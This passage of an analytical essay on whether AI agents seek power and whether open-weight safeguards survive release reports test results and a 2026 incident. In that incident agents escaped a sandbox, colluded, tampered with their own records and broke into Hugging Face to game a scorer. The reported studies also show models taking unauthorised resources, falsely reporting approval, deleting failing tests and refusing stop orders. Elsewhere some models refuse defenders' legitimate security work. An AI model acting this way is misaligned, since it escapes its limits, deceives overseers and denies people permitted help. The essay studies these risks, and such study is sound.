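When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it about sixteen times as often when it helped with the job as when it didn't, as one would expect if they were using it to complete the task. Dramatic language made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the models were acting out a story. Vague rules had some effect, but models used the shortcut most often when the rules were clear and the official procedure was blocked, so unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

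Most of the models that broke the rules had tried the official procedure first. In one run, GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.AI, reduced the service's costs but was still 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall in its own run, reported it and left the job unfinished.

Google's two Gemini models each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of runs and together accounted for two thirds of all cases. No other model, including the four open-weight ones, exceeded 6.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

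Two simple precautions reduced violations. In a follow-up on the three jobs with the most violations, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. LeCun could fairly cite this as evidence that guardrails work, though 4 violations in 18 runs would be far too many for a powerful system.

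Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users' interests, and some of the shortcuts were closer to ordinary rule-breaking than to power-seeking. But the researchers did find some false reports, including one in which a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

### Threats and orders to stop

A larger test gave similarly low rates. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. They looked for cases in which a model took more access or control than its task required, resisted termination or hid what it was doing. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of the tasks. The estimated rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's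 cases occurred because it was confused and started later tasks before they were assigned.

In some runs the researchers warned the models that a pass rate below 70 per cent would lead to their termination. The AI judge flagged power-seeking in 1 per cent of tasks with this threat alone and 2 per cent without it, so the threat did not bring out a hidden survival drive. But when Claude Opus 4.6's score fell below the threshold, it went back to repair earlier failures and openly gave the threshold as its reason.

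Task difficulty affected power-seeking more than the threat did. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those they finished in five or fewer. Some also cheated when they got stuck. GPT-5.2, for example, deleted a test it could not pass. Grok 4 Fast kept a clean record by giving up on hard tasks early and leaving the tests alone, but it did not finish most of its tasks.

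Azarm and colleagues sometimes interrupted a task with a security alert that told the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, even though the alerts contained the correct code. Both models treated the alerts as possibly fake. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, which is reasonable, because a model that stopped for anyone who claimed authority would be easy to sabotage. But someone who urgently needs to stop a machine faces much the same problem whether it refuses in order to finish its work or because it treats the order as fake.

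### What reinforcement learning does

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, might encourage power-seeking because power often helps to get results. In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios for testing this. They cover six kinds of behaviour, including a model evading shutdown, copying itself and pretending to share people's values.

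*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to test OLMo-3, an open-weight model whose developers also released copies saved at many points during training. An AI judge decided whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning the scenarios are meant to detect.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
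| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting level. For a larger version of the model, it started at 35.5 per cent and ended at 22.4. This counts against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking.

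The exact figures are less reliable than the overall fall. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers, and on 55 per cent near the peak. The test also measures what a model writes, not what it does. The reinforcement learning in this study rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow training may put less pressure on a model to seek power than broader training does.

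OpenAI's results with agents it was training for long tasks were less reassuring. The company reported that unintended communication between them "rose sharply over the course of training", according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents taking the test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

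OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

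The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found a way to produce the right answers. But they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone.

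The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access and infrastructure for agents to share | 66 |
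| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

One of the two models involved in the attack did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully. Even so, the third row is what Bostrom's thesis would predict. Two thirds of the agents, which had a test to pass, showed an interest in resources useful for many purposes.

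The agents also helped each other, which fits the theory less well. Many shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores. Some ran risky experiments to benefit the group, and several of these agents ended their own runs as a result. An agent with a strong survival drive would be unlikely to take that risk, and so would a coffee robot that cared only about its own coffee. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations, which might explain the behaviour. The investigators were not asked to find out how it arose.

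Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher because it would have been improper. Hardly any considered alerting a human, and none did.

Wijk and colleagues found many attempts by agents to get past automatic checks, but only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people. The agents tampered with some records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer, although people would have relied on those records too. None of this shows a long-term plan to gain power. But the investigation covered one week and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

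Forlini describes the episode as an extended form of reward hacking. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. In the controlled tests, models had also broken the rules most often when the official route was blocked or the task was hard. But the scale of the attack was new, and at its peak more than 90 per cent of the agents exchanging messages took part.

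### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. As Constantin reports, he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, had a similar view. "It's not gone rogue," he said of the AI in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), adding that it had a task to do and cheated.

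They have a strong case about the engineering. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is harder to defend. OpenAI has not published its prompt, but the investigators report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay". He thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean the agents had developed malicious goals.

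LeCun's statement makes more sense if "asked" refers to what training had rewarded, such as passing tests, rather than to the written instructions. But on that reading, OpenAI's agents pursued something other than what OpenAI wanted. Bengio thought this gap between intended and actual goals was central to the 2019 debate.

On either reading, LeCun's account is consistent with instrumental convergence and comes close to describing it, since Russell's coffee robot also does what somebody asked. The July agents sought access to other people's systems because they expected it to help them pass a test.

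The incident supports the narrower claim that capable agents will sometimes take power they have no right to when an ordinary task seems to call for it. It does not confirm the whole thesis, because these agents all had nearly the same goal and showed little interest in keeping themselves running.

The leaky sandboxes supplied only one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control, the opportunity. They do not explain why so many of the agents used it. Better sandboxes would have prevented this attack, but the agents would have been just as willing to carry out another.

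Cotra, one of the investigators, was far more alarmed than LeCun. Writing after the investigation, Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier and felt that it was more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, one that could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. In Cotra's view, the July agents did little to hide from people only because they were concentrating on the scorer.

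"More than half of the way" is a judgement about a trend, not a measurement, and a takeover would require agents to pursue something much larger than a test score. But Cotra's worry gets some support from the finding that agents near the end of their runs passed their work on to others, so the group's projects outlasted the agents that had started them.

The attack faded after many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because of an outside process unrelated to the break-in. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. Some of those agents noticed they had lost access and decided to wait. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the agents would have resisted an order to shut down.

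## Whether chosen objectives and guardrails survive open release

When LeCun told TIME that "We set their goals", he meant the people who build AI systems. With an open-weight model, that group includes everybody who downloads it. Suppose LeCun is right that intelligence brings no desire for power, and that a careful developer can give a model safe objectives. There is still an argument against counting on those objectives after release:

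1. A model's objectives and guardrails depend on its weights and on the software around them.
2. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can change both.
3. So the developer's choices last only as long as each holder leaves them alone.

This argument is about who does the designing, and it would hold even if no machine ever wanted anything.

Amodei made the practical side of this argument when he told the Senate in July 2023 that a released model is "entirely out of your hands" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He thought the open models of the time carried fairly limited risks, and he worried more about where they were heading. He allowed that someone might find a way to release a model with guardrails that are harder to remove, and he urged the senators to challenge advocates of open release to do it.

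### How long safety training lasts

Developers usually add a language model's refusals after it has learned most of what it knows. In 2023 several teams found that a little further training could undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which summarises this early work, notes that even retraining on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. A business that adapts a model for its customers might damage the guardrails by accident. Another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But removing protections is much cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can reverse it.

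Researchers have since tried to make guardrails that withstand retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defences usually do much better in their developers' tests than when others attack them. The few that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested such defences systematically, also found that they mostly fail. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the resources needed to remove them.

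People outside research laboratories also remove safeguards from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a test of how far models would help terrorists, in which modified open-weight copies had almost no guardrails left. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models, where modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

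### Removing knowledge and fixing goals

A more promising approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. The filtered models scored much lower on questions about related but fairly harmless topics, and showed no loss in other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had.

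O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training material, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that their models were small by current standards and that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a document.

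Later results are mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during a model's initial training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that filtering reduces unwanted abilities more in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models cause the most concern. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing information from a model does not guarantee resistance to tampering, and that filtering may have little effect of its own. Casper and colleagues also mention a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in which filtering did not work.

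Even perfect filtering would protect people mainly against misuse and would not give a model safe goals. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering has worked much less well on what they call propensities, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, than on precise scientific facts. They suspect this is because models learn such facts from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove. A propensity doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour in order to avoid it.

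Filtering aims to produce a model that cannot help with a harmful task because it never learned how. Safety training produces something closer to a locksmith who has promised not to help burglars. He still knows how to pick locks, so he only has to change his mind.

The skills an agent would need to gain power, such as planning, persuasion and writing code, are also the ones customers pay for, so a developer cannot filter them out and still have a useful agent. Casper and colleagues raise a narrower question, still unanswered, of whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computer systems without also making it worse at defending them.

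*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which confines dangerous knowledge to separate parts of the model. A developer can switch those parts on for trusted users and off for everyone else, and could in principle publish a model without them. But this method, too, controls what a model knows and does not change its goals.

LeCun might dislike all of these methods for a different reason. *Position* (2026) argues that techniques meant to make AI safe can also be used for censorship, because whoever filters the training data can suppress a historical event or a political view as easily as a recipe for a weapon. A guardrail that nobody can remove could do harm as well as good if the wrong people had put it there.

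### The guardrails LeCun has in mind

LeCun could fairly say that refusals trained into a language model are the kind of guardrail he distrusts. He conceded in 2023 that his promise of safety covers only objective-driven systems. But the models people download are still largely language models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text.

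Releasing objective-driven systems instead would not solve the problem. The new owner of the robot that carries hot tea past a toddler, for example, could delete its guardrail.

| Plan | Total cost with the guardrail | Total cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 100 | 100 |
| Walk straight past the toddler | 510 | 10 |
| Go round the sofa | 15 | 15 |

LeCun's design protects its hard-wired costs from the system's own learning, but a person with a copy can still change them. His design may even make this easier, because making guardrails easy for engineers to find and inspect also makes them easier for other people to delete.

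Filtering training data would not carry over easily to his design either, because the guardrail works only on harms that the world model can predict. If a developer removed everything about burns from the robot's training data, people could not easily use the robot to burn someone on purpose, but the robot would not know how to avoid burning someone by accident.

LeCun's best reply builds on his 2019 remark that carmakers do not leave out the brakes. Anyone with a few tools can remove the brakes from their own car, but governments still let people own cars because hardly anyone wants to do this and the law deals with those who do. Most people who download an AI assistant likewise want it to behave well. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech trade fair in 2026 he made a related point about email, which brought spam and scams that people then fixed. Email is a good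 example for him because spam filters solved much of the problem and nobody had to stop the public from sending messages.

LeCun's reply is reasonable for harms on the scale of spam. But a driver who removes the brakes is likely to be among the first people hurt, while somebody who removes a model's guardrails usually expects other people to suffer. Spam filters also improved through a huge number of failures that each did little harm. The reply works as long as one altered copy can't do too much damage before somebody stops it, which depends on how capable the model is.

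### A user who asked for world domination

Giving an AI system a destructive goal takes little effort. In 2023 a user told ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*. Auto-GPT was a new program that let a language model work through a task step by step without a fresh prompt each time. LeCun had argued that builders would have no good reason to give a machine a desire to dominate, but this user did so anyway, perhaps for the video that appeared on YouTube.

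ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI agents and posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers, but achieved nothing else. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained that agents of that period struggled with long plans and kept repeating their mistakes.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5, which is not open-weight, through OpenAI's official service. So a user does not need the weights to give a model a terrible goal. But OpenAI could have closed the account at any time, whereas no company could have cut off a user running a downloaded model on a private computer.

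Amodei told the senators that summer that agents like Auto-GPT were not yet very effective but might be "a taste of the future". Three years later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A new ChaosGPT would still almost certainly fail to destroy humanity, which is vastly harder than breaking into a company, but it could now be competent enough to do a good deal of harm in the attempt.

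### Could selection bring the drives back?

LeCun argues that AI systems lack a drive to survive or dominate because they have not gone through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replies that they may yet go through it. He argues that selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits and vary in how well they spread.

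In Hendrycks's main example, companies give their AI agents business goals along with limits on how to pursue them. A responsible company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught doing so. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will sometimes do better and never needs to do worse. Rivals copy whatever succeeds, and he expects agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid deactivation to spread in the same way, because those habits help them achieve their goals. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they advance at people's expense, whether or not they feel anything.

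If he is right, it would not be enough for most developers to build safe systems. This also weakens the answer LeCun could give to Perrigo, that competition cannot favour a desire for power if no AI system has one. With open weights, many people can introduce variations, including ones like ChaosGPT's, and nobody can withdraw a bad one.

A small advantage in copying could matter a great deal over time. Suppose one copy in 100 has weak limits, and in each round these copies produce 10 per cent more copies than the rest. They make up just over half of all copies after 49 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100. But if people dislike them and make 10 per cent fewer copies of them, they fall to less than one in 10,000 after 49 rounds. The argument therefore depends on which traits lead to more copies, and for now people decide that.

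The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, comparing AI development to domestication. Farmers and dog owners bred animals for obedience and a mild temper, and people may select AI systems for the same qualities, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

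The open-weight models that people have modified so far fit the domestication account better. There are many variants, and copies last as long as somebody keeps the file. But people who disable a model's safeguards generally want it to refuse less, so they are selecting for obedience to the user. This makes misuse easier without giving the model any attachment to its own survival. A downloaded model also doesn't have to compete to survive, because its file can sit unchanged on a disk for years.

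However, how reassuring domestication is depends on what the breeder wants, and people have also bred dogs to fight. As in Hendrycks's example, a company may prefer an agent that cheats regulators if the company keeps the profit and the harm falls on strangers. His argument would be much stronger if agents began choosing and copying their own successors, because people would then have no part in the choice.

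Hendrycks's argument about competition does not depend on open release, because companies with closed models also compete. Open release matters more for his proposed remedies, which are careful design of agents' motives, limits on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation. Someone with the weights can undo the first two, so much would then depend on the institutions.

### Defenders, scrutiny and closed models

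In July 2026, a large group of technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues for releasing them anyway because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outside scrutiny finds faults, and closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect.

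The break-in at Hugging Face that month gives all of this some support. The agents responsible came from OpenAI, a closed laboratory, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines, so no stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company.

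This is the best practical evidence for LeCun's view that open models help the good side, because it shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them in an emergency. A company with a closed model could also meet that need by approving defenders in advance, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Closed models' guardrails are not reliable either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That would be roughly 7 per cent per attempt if the attempts were independent. But attackers on a closed service have to keep trying, and the company may notice and block their accounts. Once someone has removed the guardrails from an open-weight model, they stay off, and other people can download the modified model.

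Having more defenders than attackers also does not guarantee that defence will win. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei agreed with much of the open letter but doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, but his example is strong because even a very large number of defenders with the same model could not vaccinate the world quickly.

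Scrutiny has benefits too. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the most advanced ones. But a developer cannot make a repair reach every copy of an open model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

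*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends work on tracing harmful models after release, since prevention alone will not be enough. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how a limited group uses a model and can still withdraw it. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

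A useful test of an open-weight model has to measure how the model behaves after someone tries to retrain it for harm. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported such a test before release.
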